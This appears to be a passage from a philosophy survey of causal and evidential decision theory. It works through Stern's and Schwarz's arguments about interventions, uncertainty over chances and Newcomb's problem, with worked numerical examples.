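The *covariance* of A and O is Cr(A & O) − Cr(A) × Cr(O). It is zero if they are independent in her credences and positive if each makes the other more likely. Multiplying out the product gives:

Cr(A) × Cr(O) = w²p₁q₁ + (1 − w)²p₂q₂ + w(1 − w)(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

Now subtract this from Cr(A & O). Since w − w² and (1 − w) − (1 − w)² both equal w(1 − w), the result is:

w(1 − w)(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − p₁q₂ − p₂q₁) = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

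The factor w(1 − w) measures her uncertainty. It is largest when she is equally confident in both hypotheses and zero when she is certain of one. The factor p₁ − p₂ measures how much the hypotheses differ about the act, and so how strongly the act is evidence for one of them. The factor q₁ − q₂ measures how much the outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. If none of these is zero, learning that she performs A changes her confidence in each hypothesis, and therefore her confidence in O. A and O are then correlated even if no causal path connects them.

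Stern illustrates this with figures from a paper by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Two events, x and y, are independent on each of two chance distributions. Their chances are 0.4 and 0.2 on one distribution, and 0.6 and 0.8 on the other. Someone who is equally confident in both distributions has a credence of 0.5 in each event. Her credence that both occur is 0.28, whereas it would be 0.25 if the events were independent in her credences. The formula gives this difference as 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.03. Learning y therefore raises her credence in x from 0.5 to 0.56.

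When an agent has more than two hypotheses, the effects can cancel. Suppose she has three equally likely hypotheses, on which the chances of A are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the chances of O are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Performing A shifts her credence from the first hypothesis to the third, but both give O a chance of 0.3, so her credence in O stays at 0.4. Such a balance would be a coincidence. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern proves that if all the hypotheses assign the same chance to one of two events, the events remain independent however many hypotheses are averaged and whatever their weights. He later uses this result to defend a restriction on the chances of genuine choices.

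### Paying for an act that does nothing

Schwarz showed in 2017 how this kind of correlation can mislead an agent who conditions on interventions. In his graph, an act and an outcome have a common cause, and an intervention variable has a single arrow into the act. We can apply the graph to his example of the substance that only seems to prevent disease, where the common cause is concern for one's health. Suppose the agent knows that the substance does nothing, and that her decision whether to take it is an intervention, independent in chance of how much she cares about her health.

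But she does not know the chances. Perhaps two research groups have published rival figures, and she knows that one group is right. On the High hypothesis, the chance that she decides to take the substance is 0.9, and so is the chance that she stays healthy. On the Low hypothesis, both chances are 0.1. She thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Schwarz then calculates as follows.

1. Before she considers her choice, her credence that she will take the substance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Her credence that she will stay healthy is also 0.5.
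2. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in High given that she takes the substance is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. Her credence in Low is 0.1.
3. Her credence that she will stay healthy, given that she takes the substance, is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she declines the substance, her credences in High and Low are reversed, and her credence that she will stay healthy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

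Suppose that she values good health at 100 and that taking the substance lowers the value of her outcome by 10. Conditioning on her intervention gives a value of 82 − 10 = 72 for taking the substance and 18 for declining it. The rule therefore recommends taking it, and would do so for any reduction smaller than 64. But her expected values under each hypothesis are as follows.

| | High is true | Low is true |
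|---|---|---|
| Take the substance | 90 − 10 = 80 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Decline it | 90 | 10 |

Whichever hypothesis is true, taking the substance leaves her worse off by 10. Her decision cannot change the chances, just as a smoker cannot change her genes and someone facing Newcomb's problem cannot change what is in the box. Taking the substance would only give her good news about which research group is right.

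Within each hypothesis, the intervention makes her decision independent of both her concern for her health and her health itself. The correlation appears only when she averages over the hypotheses, so cutting arrows in the graph cannot remove it. Schwarz adds that the example does not need a separate variable for the intervention, since any correlation between the act and the High hypothesis would have the same effect.

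Schwarz concludes that Glymour and Meek were wrong to think that causal and evidential decision theorists could share a formula and disagree only about what to condition on. Conditioning on interventions does not yield a recognizably causal theory when the agent is unsure of the chances. Stern says that Glymour and Meek mention a version of this difficulty but do not fully appreciate its importance.

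Stern makes the same objection to Pearl's formula, but its force there depends largely on how one reads the do-operator. Suppose the agent uses the deletion reading and works out the effect of taking the substance under each hypothesis separately. Her probability of staying healthy is then 0.9 under High and 0.1 under Low, whatever she does. If she averages these figures using her original credences, she gets 0.5 for both options and declines the substance. She avoids the error only because she no longer conditions on her choice.

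One objection is that the example assigns probabilities to the agent's own decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that "prediction crowds out deliberation", meaning that someone who already has a view of how likely she is to choose each option has no decision left to make. Stern replies that we can describe the case from the point of view of a bystander who considers the same hypotheses. The bystander can assign a probability to the agent's choice, and should treat that choice as evidence about her health. If he used his own credences to work out what she should do, conditioning on her intervention would still favour the useless substance.

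### Is it rational to learn from the choice?

An agent can know that her decision and her health are causally unconnected and still be right to treat them as dependent in her credences. Stern's example of the duelling meteorologists shows why. Jim puts the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai both at 0.8, Kim puts both at 0.4, and your credence that each forecaster is right is 0.5. Your credence in rain is therefore 0.6. Rain is evidence that Jim is right, so seeing it raises your credence in bad air, even though neither affects the other. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the increase, about 0.07.

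To resist this change, you would have to deny either that the rain supports Jim's forecast or that Jim's being right makes bad air more likely, and you have no grounds for denying either. Stern concludes that the Causal Markov Condition applies to chances but not directly to credences, and that a rational agent's credences must sometimes violate it.

A defender of the condition could reply that the graph must be missing something. If rain and bad air had a common cause, the condition would allow them to be correlated. But Stern points out that both forecasters treat the two as independent, whereas the effects of a common cause are normally correlated. In case someone still suspects a remote common cause of the weather in both cities, he replaces Shanghai's air with whether a European team will win the next World Cup. If Jim gives a European win a 0.8 chance and Kim gives it 0.4, rain in New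 Orleans should make you more confident of a European win.

Another possibility is that reading the forecasts amounts to learning the value of a collider, as hearing the bell does in Pearl's two-coin example. The forecasts came before the weather, so they are not effects of it. But they could still form a collider on a path between rain and bad air if one factor influenced both the forecasts and the rain, and another influenced both the forecasts and the air. Stern sees no reason why learning about chances should always involve such an arrangement. If the two forecasts arrived at different times, it would be natural to give each its own variable, and it is hard to find a plausible graph on which either would be a collider between rain and bad air. Defending the condition as a general rule for credences would require a hidden path in every case of this kind.

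### What if she doesn't average the hypotheses?

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, suggest a different way to keep the Markov condition for credences. They want a causal graph to represent the causal structure an agent believes in, and the probabilities after an intervention to represent her credences on the supposition that it occurs. Averaging chance distributions can destroy independence, so they allow an agent's credences to be indeterminate. A set of distributions represents her opinions, and she need not combine them into one.

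In the weather example, the set would contain Jim's distribution and Kim's. Bad air has a probability of 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other. When you see rain, you update each distribution separately, and neither probability changes because rain and bad air are independent in both. You never form the average credence of 0.6, so it can't rise to 0.67. The same approach would keep High and Low separate in the health example. Taking the substance does worse by 10 on each distribution, so the agent would decline it under a rule that respects unanimous rankings.

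For this to work, the set must not be *convex*. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and averages of Jim's and Kim's distributions make rain and bad air correlated, so including them would bring the problem back. A note in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* says that the proposal does not require convexity. Levi held that such sets should be convex, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had earlier argued, using the figures that Stern borrowed to illustrate averaging, that requiring convexity leads to irrational choices.

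Stern accepts that indeterminate credences can be rational, but denies that they solve the problem. Suppose you are equally confident that a coin is fair and that it has two heads. A credence of 0.75 that it will land heads is clearly permissible, even though neither hypothesis puts the chance at 0.75. In the weather example, too, you have a definite opinion about how likely each forecaster is to be right. The usual reason for representing someone's opinions with a set of distributions is that she has no such opinion. Stern says that most defenders of indeterminate credences, including Joyce and Levi, agree that someone who has one should use it to average the distributions.

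Zhang and colleagues leave this case open, saying in a note that they are undecided about an agent who assigns probabilities to the members of her set. Ignoring those probabilities seems unreasonable to them, but reducing everything to a single distribution would mean giving up the Markov condition for credences. They suggest that her opinions may consist of both the set and the probabilities she assigns to its members.

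Keeping both would not by itself settle what she should do. In the health example, she assigns 0.5 to High and 0.5 to Low, but if she supposes that she takes the substance, these become 0.9 and 0.1. A decision rule must specify which weights to use. The updated weights give the substance a value of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, as before, while the original weights give it 40. If she had no weights at all, she would need another rule whenever the better option differed between hypotheses.

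*Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* raises a more general difficulty. It distinguishes several meanings of independence that are possible when a set of probability distributions replaces a single one, and argues that none provides a compelling basis for interpreting an imprecise Bayesian network causally. Zhang and colleagues rely on one of these meanings, on which two variables are independent if they are independent under every distribution in the set.

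### Evaluating the act under each hypothesis

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, changes the decision rule and leaves the agent's beliefs alone. He keeps the form of Lewis's formula but replaces dependency hypotheses with causal hypotheses, and treats the agent's options as interventions:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) × V(do(A=a), K)

The sum runs over the causal hypotheses K. Cr(K) is the agent's unconditional credence in K, and V(do(A=a), K) is the value she expects from intervening to do a if K is true. A causal hypothesis includes a chance distribution, so one graph can belong to several hypotheses. An agent who entertains two graphs, each with two possible chance distributions, has four causal hypotheses.

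In the health example, taking the substance is worth 80 under High and 0 under Low, and declining it is worth 90 under High and 10 under Low. Her credence in each hypothesis is 0.5, so the theory assigns 40 to taking it (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0) and 50 to declining it (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10), and therefore recommends declining. Taking the substance would be evidence for High, but, as in Lewis's formula, that evidence doesn't affect the calculation.

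Under the theory, the possibility that the substance works still affects what she should do. Suppose she gives credence x to a hypothesis on which her chance of staying healthy is 0.9 if she takes the substance and 0.1 if she doesn't, and divides the rest equally between High and Low. Taking the substance then adds 80x to the expected value of her health and costs 10, so she should take it if x is greater than 1/8. If she is certain that the substance does nothing, x is zero and she has no reason to pay for it.

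A simpler remedy would be to consider only states that the act does not affect. If the agent is certain that the substance does nothing, she can use health itself as the state. Her credence that she will stay healthy is 0.5, so taking the substance is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40, and declining it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Stern's theory gives the same values. But this method does not work for an agent who is unsure whether the substance affects her health. Stern wants a theory that also covers that case, so his states are hypotheses about causes and chances.

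Schwarz describes Stern's theory as "doubly causal". Using unconditional credences removes correlations between the act and the causal hypotheses, and treating the act as an intervention removes correlations between the act and its causes within a hypothesis. Treating the act as an intervention was enough in the original smoking example, where the agent knew all the chances and had only one hypothesis to consider, but it was not enough in the health example.

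Stern's theory abandons the rule that causal and evidential theorists were supposed to share. He used to think that the example ruled out any attempt to get causal advice from that rule. In *The Chances of Choices*, he calls this conclusion somewhat hasty, because suitable constraints on the chances of genuine choices would remove the correlation. But he notes that his 2017 theory gives causal recommendations without such constraints, provided that the agent has no exotic evidence, and that some people may think this justifies giving up the shared rule. Others may doubt that the agent should ignore what her choice reveals about the chances.

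### How finely must she divide the possibilities?

The repair fails if the agent's hypotheses are too coarse. Suppose she combines High and Low, which have the same causal graph, into a single hypothesis that specifies only that the substance does not affect her health. Her credence in this combined hypothesis is 1. Within it, her credence that she will stay healthy is 0.82 if she takes the substance and 0.18 if she doesn't. Stern's formula then gives 72 for taking the substance and 18 for not taking it, so she again pays for something she knows won't affect her health. To avoid this, she must distinguish hypotheses by their chances as well as by their causal graphs.

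We can use the covariance formula to see how fine the division must be. We can safely combine two hypotheses if they assign the outcome the same chance under each option, even if they differ on how likely she is to choose each option. For example, if both give her a 0.9 chance of staying healthy whatever she does, her choice may be evidence for one hypothesis over the other, but not about her health. The risk comes from combining hypotheses that differ both on how likely she is to choose each option and on how likely she is to stay healthy.

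This matters for one of Stern's own suggestions. He worries that an agent cannot deliberate properly if her causal hypotheses state the chance that she will decide in a particular way. He suggests either leaving her decision out of the model's variables or letting a causal hypothesis include a set of chance distributions, so that it does not specify a single chance for her decision. Such a set would be harmless if its distributions differed only in how likely she was to take the substance. But a set that contained both High and Low would be the combined hypothesis that misled her.

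Lewis avoided the problem by requiring dependency hypotheses to be maximally specific. Each one specifies the chances of everything outside the agent's control and how the chances of everything else depend on what she does. Once she supposes such a hypothesis is true, her choice cannot give her further evidence about the chances of the things she cares about.

Maximal specificity also ensures that the agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Lewis argued for this by contradiction. If she could, a full account of what depends on her actions would have to include that influence. But the full account would be correct whatever she did, and it would itself be a dependency hypothesis, so she would have no influence over which hypothesis was true.

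States do not always need to be so detailed. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* gives Lewis's definition of a *rich* set of states, in which learning the true dependency hypothesis would not change the value of taking any given option in any given state. Good health and bad health form a rich set, since taking the substance and staying healthy is worth 90 on any hypothesis. The combined hypothesis is not rich, because learning that High is true changes the value of taking the substance from 72 to 80. But a rich set does not guarantee good advice, since the weights matter too. If the agent weighted good and bad health by her credences conditional on taking the substance, she would again get 0.82 × 90 + 0.18 × (−10) = 72.

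Lewis requires dependency hypotheses to be maximally specific, and Joyce objects that people cannot entertain hypotheses that detailed. Stern answers that a causal hypothesis can leave out most of the world. If a gene affects cancer only by changing people's diets, a graph with an arrow straight from the gene to cancer is still correct, even though it omits diet. Stern therefore treats a hypothesis about a few variables as a disjunction of more detailed hypotheses about many variables. An agent can deliberate about a "small world" and still make a choice that is rational in the "grand world" that contains everything.

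Leaving out diet is different from combining High and Low. An agent can ignore the details of how a cause works as long as they don't affect the chances in her simpler model. Detailed hypotheses that fit the same simple hypothesis may describe different ways the gene causes cancer, but they all give the same chance of cancer among people with the gene. High and Low give different chances of staying healthy, which is already one of the agent's variables.

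The requirement to include common causes is still demanding, since people are rarely sure that they have thought of them all. Stern's ideally rational agent includes every variable that she believes might be a common cause, and divides her credence between hypotheses on which each is a common cause and hypotheses on which it is not. He accepts that ordinary people may sometimes have to ignore possible common causes, but considers this less than ideally rational. He also suggests that one could relax the requirement, for instance by letting an agent omit a remote common cause if she includes a more immediate one that screens it off.

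A further worry is that Lewis's argument no longer applies, because the agent might influence which hypothesis is true if the hypotheses are not maximally specific. Stern replies that a causal hypothesis already describes the effects of intervening on the act, so it should include any influence she has. If that is not enough, he would require her hypotheses to include any causal relation between her choice and the hypotheses themselves. They would still include much less than a complete description of the world.

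Standard causal models also limit how finely an agent can divide the possibilities. In his original post, Schwarz suggested that Stern's theory did not need interventions. An agent facing Newcomb's problem could use two causal hypotheses with the same graph. The chance that the opaque box contains the million is 1 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under each, so averaging over the hypotheses with unconditional credences favours two-boxing even if she does not treat her choice as an intervention.

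Schwarz retracted this suggestion in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. Causal models usually have to satisfy a *Minimality Condition*, which forbids any arrow that could be removed without violating the Causal Markov Condition. If the chance that the box contains the million is 1, it is presumably still 1 whatever the predictor forecast. The contents are then independent of the forecast, so the condition rules out an arrow from the forecast to the contents. But the graph needs that arrow, because the forecast did cause the contents.

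Schwarz considers giving the model unusual conditional probabilities, so that the contents depend on the forecast but the agent's choice is no evidence about either. He does not find this wholly unreasonable, but says that, unlike standard models, it builds causal relations into the probabilities. Stern recognizes that the chances in his models cannot fit Lewis's view that past events always have a chance of 0 or 1, because a variable whose value is already certain cannot be correlated with anything.

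Schwarz concludes that an orthodox causal model arguably has to represent Newcomb's problem with a single causal hypothesis, at least if the agent knows the predictor's success rate. Stern's theory averages over causal hypotheses, so if there is only one, it can recommend two-boxing only if the agent's choice counts as an intervention.

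## What happens when the agent's choice is not an intervention?

An agent in Newcomb's problem can regard her choice as an intervention only if the choice has a cause independent of her disposition, and it may not have one. Schwarz raised this difficulty in the same 2017 post where he showed how uncertainty about chances misleads an agent who conditions on interventions.

### A choice with no independent cause

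The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the agent's disposition to her choice and to the forecast, from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box, and from the contents and the choice to her winnings. Schwarz asks why the predictor sometimes errs. Perhaps her disposition does not fully determine her choice, or perhaps it does, but the predictor has only imperfect evidence of her disposition. If all the errors come from imperfect evidence, nothing besides her disposition influences her choice. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, she should condition on an intervention, but in this case there is no intervention.

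Suppose 1,000 people face this version of the problem. Half are disposed to take one box and half to take both, and everyone acts on their disposition. The predictor reads each disposition correctly with probability 0.9, which gives the following expected numbers.

| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 450 | 50 |
| Take both boxes | 50 | 450 |

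If the agent conditions on the act itself, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. If she could condition on an intervention, the probability of the million would be 0.5 either way, so one-boxing would be worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. So on Glymour and Meek's approach, the case for two-boxing depends on an intervention, a cause that this version of the story does not contain.

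Schwarz argues that the agent still has a real choice. She lacks only libertarian freedom, the power to act in ways that earlier causes do not determine. He argues that a theory of rational choice should not presuppose such freedom. Philosophers disagree about whether the idea is coherent, and almost nobody thinks that robots have libertarian freedom, although robots face decisions and many people study decision theory to program them.

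Adding randomness to her choice would not necessarily help. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles occasionally move her arm, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, and conditioning on them would give the causal values of $500,000 and $501,000. But she does not control them, and they need not depend on her beliefs or desires. The calculation would give her expected payoff if a twitch moved her arm, but she wants to know what to do when her deliberation moves it.

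Stern has a similar example in which the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The subject has no influence over the air pressure, so she should be certain that her decision is not an intervention. Whether her decision is an intervention depends on whether her deliberation is itself a source of the errors, which can't be determined from the predictor's success rate alone.

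### Why the box cannot be certain to be full

Schwarz first proposed to do without interventions by using two hypotheses, one on which the box is certainly full and one on which it is certainly empty. He withdrew the proposal because it conflicts with the Minimality Condition, so its viability depends on how well supported that condition is.

Minimality rules out idle arrows, meaning those that one could delete without violating the Causal Markov Condition. Without such a requirement, one could draw extra arrows between unrelated variables, and the model would still be consistent with the chances. Schwarz notes that causal modellers commonly treat Minimality as an axiom.

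In the original model, the chance that the box contains the million is 1 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and 0 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing, so the arrow from the forecast to the contents is not idle. The arrow becomes idle under the hypothesis that the box is certain to be full, even though the forecast still led the predictor to fill it.

A defender might point out that causal models sometimes have to allow for causes that leave no correlation, as when a gene's protective effect exactly balances the harm of smoking. That case violates faithfulness but not Minimality. Smoking still raises the cancer rate among people who have the gene, so deleting the arrow from smoking to cancer would violate the Causal Markov Condition. But if the box is certain to be full, the forecast makes no difference in any group of cases, so Minimality is violated too. Giving up Minimality is more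 drastic than giving up faithfulness because Minimality is the weaker requirement.

The two hypotheses also conflict with what the agent knows about the predictor. If the box is certain to be full, the predictor certainly forecast one-boxing, which is correct for everyone disposed to take one box and wrong for everyone disposed to take both. If the box is certain to be empty, the reverse is true. Neither hypothesis gives the predictor a 90% success rate for both kinds of people. An agent who is sure of that rate, and takes it to be a fact about the chances in the model, must therefore reject both hypotheses. This helps to explain why Schwarz restricts his conclusion to cases where the agent knows how reliable the predictor is.

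A causalist could answer that the chances in question belong to different times. Before the predictor examined the agent, a correct forecast had a chance of 0.9. By the time she chooses, the forecast is in the past, and on Lewis's view its chance is 0 or 1. Both claims can be true, but a standard causal model has only one set of chances, and it needs the earlier ones to show how the forecast depends on her disposition.

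The causalist might try to rely on the non-standard chances that Schwarz considers. On the hypothesis that the box is certain to be empty, it would still be full conditional on a forecast of one-boxing, even though such a forecast has no chance of having occurred. The usual ratio definition of conditional chance would involve dividing by zero here, so the modeller would have to stipulate a value. The stipulations must also be asymmetrical. Given a forecast of one-boxing, it should be likely that the agent takes one box and that the box is full. But given that she takes one box, a forecast of one-boxing must remain unlikely, since otherwise her choice would again be evidence for the million.

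A causalist can use such chances, because Lewis's dependency hypotheses are not causal models and do not have to satisfy Minimality. But a modeller who tailors the conditional chances to the causal facts can no longer claim, as Glymour and Meek hoped to, that causal advice follows from ordinary conditional probabilities and an independently supported theory of causal graphs.

Orthodox models allow only one hypothesis, so averaging does not help the agent. She also has no intervention available, because she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's 2017 theory recommends acting on a spurious correlation in such cases, and he wonders how much it improves on Glymour and Meek's theory.

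That conclusion is slightly too strong. Stern defines do(A=a) as conditioning on a value of some cause that the model omits. If there is no such cause, the expression has no value, and his theory does not rank the options. It recommends one-boxing only if someone substitutes the act for the missing intervention. Stern says the theory's causal advice rests on a substantial assumption about choice, and he offers the theory for decisions in which agents represent themselves as intervening. But without an intervention, the theory still gives causal decision theorists no reason to take both boxes.

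### Deleting the arrows anyway

On the deletion reading, the do-operator removes the arrow from the agent's disposition to her choice, whether or not any real cause could break that connection. Pearl's formula then gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, even if her disposition fully determines what she does. Schwarz's point about missing interventions counts against theories that condition on an intervention, such as Glymour and Meek's, but does not show that the deletion formula recommends one-boxing.

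*Structural equations* make this calculation easier to follow. Each equation specifies exactly how a variable depends on its causes, so the only uncertainty is about variables that have no causes in the model. In Newcomb's problem, the choice matches the disposition, the forecast matches the disposition unless the predictor errs, and the box contains the million if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent is uncertain about the disposition and about whether the predictor errs, which gives four cases.

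| Disposition | Does the predictor err? | Her credence | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | No | 0.45 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box | Yes | 0.05 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | No | 0.45 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Yes | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

We fill in the last two columns by replacing the equation for her choice and keeping the others. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing in every row. Averaging the rows, weighted by her credences, gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

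The rows serve the purpose Schwarz intended for his two hypotheses, without conflicting with Minimality. In the first row the box is certainly full, but the equation for its contents still implies that it would have been empty if the forecast had been different. The causal information is in the equations, so it does not disappear when a probability reaches 1. As with the non-standard chances, one has to supply that information separately, but structural equations are already a familiar part of causal modelling. Work on causal structure and decision since Stern's papers includes Tung-Ying Wu's *Structural Decision Theory* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2021).

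In the first two rows of the table, the agent is disposed to take one box, and her disposition determines what she does, yet the last column evaluates taking both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) diagnose causal decision theory's failings under the heading "Impossible Interventions".

The agent does not have to evaluate an act that she is sure she will not perform, as one version of this worry supposes. She does not know which row she is in, so as far as she knows, she may take one box or both. She will evaluate an act that she turns out not to perform, but deliberation always involves that.

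Each row assigns a value to an act that could not occur in that row, which is more troubling. But if determinism is true, any supposition about what would have happened if someone had acted differently also involves an act that could not occur. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals addresses this by ranking what makes one possible world similar to another, and Stern quotes the ranking. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, then matching particular facts over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small, local violations. So the most similar world in which a determined one-boxer takes both boxes has the same past as ours, including the forecast, until a small violation of law shortly before she acts. Deleting an arrow from a graph represents the same idea.

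The objection has more force if she knows her disposition. Suppose she is certain that she is disposed to take one box. Her credence that the box is full is then 0.9, so the deletion formula gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing. It therefore recommends two-boxing, which is impossible according to her own model. Evidential decision theory also has a problem, because two-boxing has probability zero and the probability of the million given two-boxing is therefore undefined. Stern thinks that someone who knew she would take a particular action no matter what would have no decision to make. If he is right, neither theory needs to give her advice.

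The remaining disagreement is over what the $501,000 means. Of the 500 people who take both boxes in the example, only 50 find the million, and their average winnings are $101,000. An agent who is about to take both boxes should expect the same. Causalists don't see this as an objection, because the formula is meant to compare her options while holding the contents of the box fixed, not to predict her winnings. A critic will reply that $501,000 is the expected value for someone whose choice the predictor could not anticipate, and that she knows she is not such a person.

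### When the agent is unsure whether she is intervening

An agent may not know whether her decision is an intervention. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer's review of the book containing Stern's 2018 chapter on this possibility, Stern considers different ways of representing an agent in Newcomb's problem with causal graphs and argues that whether she should take one box or both depends on which representation is right. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) rejects the most natural way of extending Glymour and Meek's approach to agents who are unsure and instead generalizes his 2017 theory. His dissertation works out both rules in detail.

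The rule he rejects is a weighted mixture. If c is the agent's credence that she is intervening, then

U(a) = c × E(value | do(A=a)) + (1 − c) × E(value | A=a)

Here E is the expected value on each supposition. With the 90% predictor, the agent gains $1,000 by two-boxing if she is intervening and loses $799,000 if she is not. The mixture therefore recommends two-boxing only if 1,000c is greater than 799,000(1 − c), that is, if c is above 0.99875. Stern uses a 95% predictor, for which the threshold is 899/900, or about 0.9989. So even a slight doubt about whether she is intervening would justify one-boxing.

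Stern rejects the mixture because it ignores the different ways a choice can fail to be an intervention. His example is a girl called Moriah who is thinking of dyeing her skin yellow for a zombie costume. In her causal model, iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, while a weird obsession with Halloween causes both yellowish skin and ostracism at school. Moriah is sure that iron deficiency does not influence her intention to use the dye, but she is less sure that the intention does not come from an obsession with Halloween.

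Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of children suffer from fatigue, but 50% of those with yellowish skin do, and that Moriah's credence that she is intervening is 0.5. The mixture gives her a 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35% probability of fatigue if she uses the dye. Fatigue therefore wrongly counts as a reason against the dye, although she is certain that her intention has nothing to do with iron deficiency. Her only doubt is about the obsession, but because of that doubt the mixture gives weight to every correlation with yellow skin.

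Stern's alternative, *generalized interventionist decision theory*, gives the agent's intention its own variable, I. Each causal hypothesis then specifies what, if anything, in the model causes that intention:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) × V(I=iₐ, K)

Here iₐ is the intention to do a, and V(I=iₐ, K) is the value the agent expects if she forms that intention and K is true. If nothing else in the model influences the intention, it is an intervention, and the theory recommends the same choices as his 2017 theory. If something does influence it, the theory treats the intention as evidence about its causes and their other effects, but not about anything else outside her influence.

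On all of Moriah's hypotheses, her intention is independent of iron deficiency, so her probability of fatigue is 20% whether or not she uses the dye. But her probability of ostracism can depend on whether she uses it. Suppose that 10% of children are ostracized, but that if the obsession influences intentions like hers, an intention to use the dye is associated with a 40% chance of ostracism. If she divides her credence equally between this hypothesis and one on which her intention is an intervention, her probability of ostracism if she uses the dye is 25%. Stern thinks she should take account of this correlation, although dyeing her skin does not cause anyone to ostracize her.

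In Newcomb's problem, the theory agrees with the mixture because the agent's disposition can influence her choice from only one place in the model. If she has a credence of 0.99 that she is intervening, she should value one-boxing at 0.99 × $500,000 + 0.01 × $900,000 = $504,000 and two-boxing at 0.99 × $501,000 + 0.01 × $101,000 = $497,000, so she should take one box.

Stern shows how such a credence might arise by imagining 100 subjects, ten of whom have libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor is always right about the other ninety and right about the ten only half the time, so its overall success rate is 95%. A subject who knows this should be 10% confident that she is intervening.

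We need 20 free subjects out of 100 to get our 90% predictor in this way. One-boxing is then worth 0.2 × $500,000 + 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.2 × $501,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $101,000. These are exactly the evidential values. A subject's choice is no evidence about whether she is free, so averaging over whether she is free does not change the values. The theory would recommend two-boxing only if the predictor's overall success rate fell below 50.05%, the same threshold as in evidential decision theory.

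The theory can also recommend abstaining in the smoking case, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer and smoking is harmless. With the values used earlier, smoking is worth −20 and abstaining −30 if the agent is intervening. If instead the gene influences her intention as strongly as it influences smoking in general, smoking is worth −32 and abstaining −18. Smoking then has the higher expected value only if her credence that she is intervening is above 14/24, about 58%. Stern recognizes that most philosophers, including many evidential decision theorists, think she should smoke. He suggests that people tend to assume they are intervening, and that nothing in the smoking case prompts them to question this. If they are intervening, smoking is better by the same amount whether or not they have the gene, so they don't need to consider how likely they are to have it.

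He also argues that an agent can have something to decide even if she is certain that she is not intervening. He follows Michael Dummett, who pointed out that an agent who believes the predictor already knows her choice still has to choose, and that the belief doesn't help her do it. As long as she does not know what she will do, and expects to do whatever she decides, she can rule out one of the possibilities by deciding.

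In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, another review of the 2018 collection, Gallow objects to the idea that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the nature of choice. He accepts that an evidential theorist should take one box or both depending on whether the predictor can anticipate her choice. But a causal theorist recommends taking both boxes either way, because the contents of the opaque box are fixed and taking both adds $1,000 to them. Gallow describes Stern's generalized theory as a hybrid. Like causal theories, it ignores evidence an act provides about which causal hypothesis is true, but within each hypothesis it counts the evidence an act provides about things the agent cannot influence.

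If Gallow is right, the generalized theory does not repair causal decision theory, because it deliberately lets some spurious correlations guide a choice, provided that they extend to the agent's intention. How many correlations meet that condition depends on what she includes in her model. Stern accepts that an intention can be an intervention in a small model but not in a larger one, and that no decision would be an intervention in a complete model of a deterministic universe. He thinks that his theory gives plausible advice for models of every size. But an agent who believes in determinism and tries to consider everything would have to count every correlation between her intention and the things she cares about, as far as her causal hypotheses include it. A causal decision theorist would regard that as giving up the main claim of causal decision theory.

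### Can a causal theorist argue for one-boxing?

Wolfgang Spohn, a causal decision theorist, described himself in *Dependency Equilibria* as having been a fervent defender of two-boxing since 1978. By 2012 he had changed his mind, and he argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists should take one box.

He distinguishes two kinds of decision model. An ordinary model represents the agent's options, beliefs and desires, but does not represent those beliefs and desires as causes of her action. A *reflexive* model also includes the agent's decision situation, made up of her beliefs, desires and intentions, as a cause of her action.

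Such a model could support one-boxing if we treat the disposition in our example as the agent's decision situation, which causes both her choice and the forecast. Suppose we compare settings of the decision situation instead of settings of the choice. Nothing in the model causes the decision situation, so setting it deletes no arrows. Setting it to one-boxing makes her take one box and gives a 90% chance of the million, which is worth $900,000. Setting it to two-boxing is worth $101,000. These match the evidential values, but the difference between them is an effect of what we set. A correlation that is spurious when someone chooses between boxes would therefore be causal if they were choosing between dispositions.

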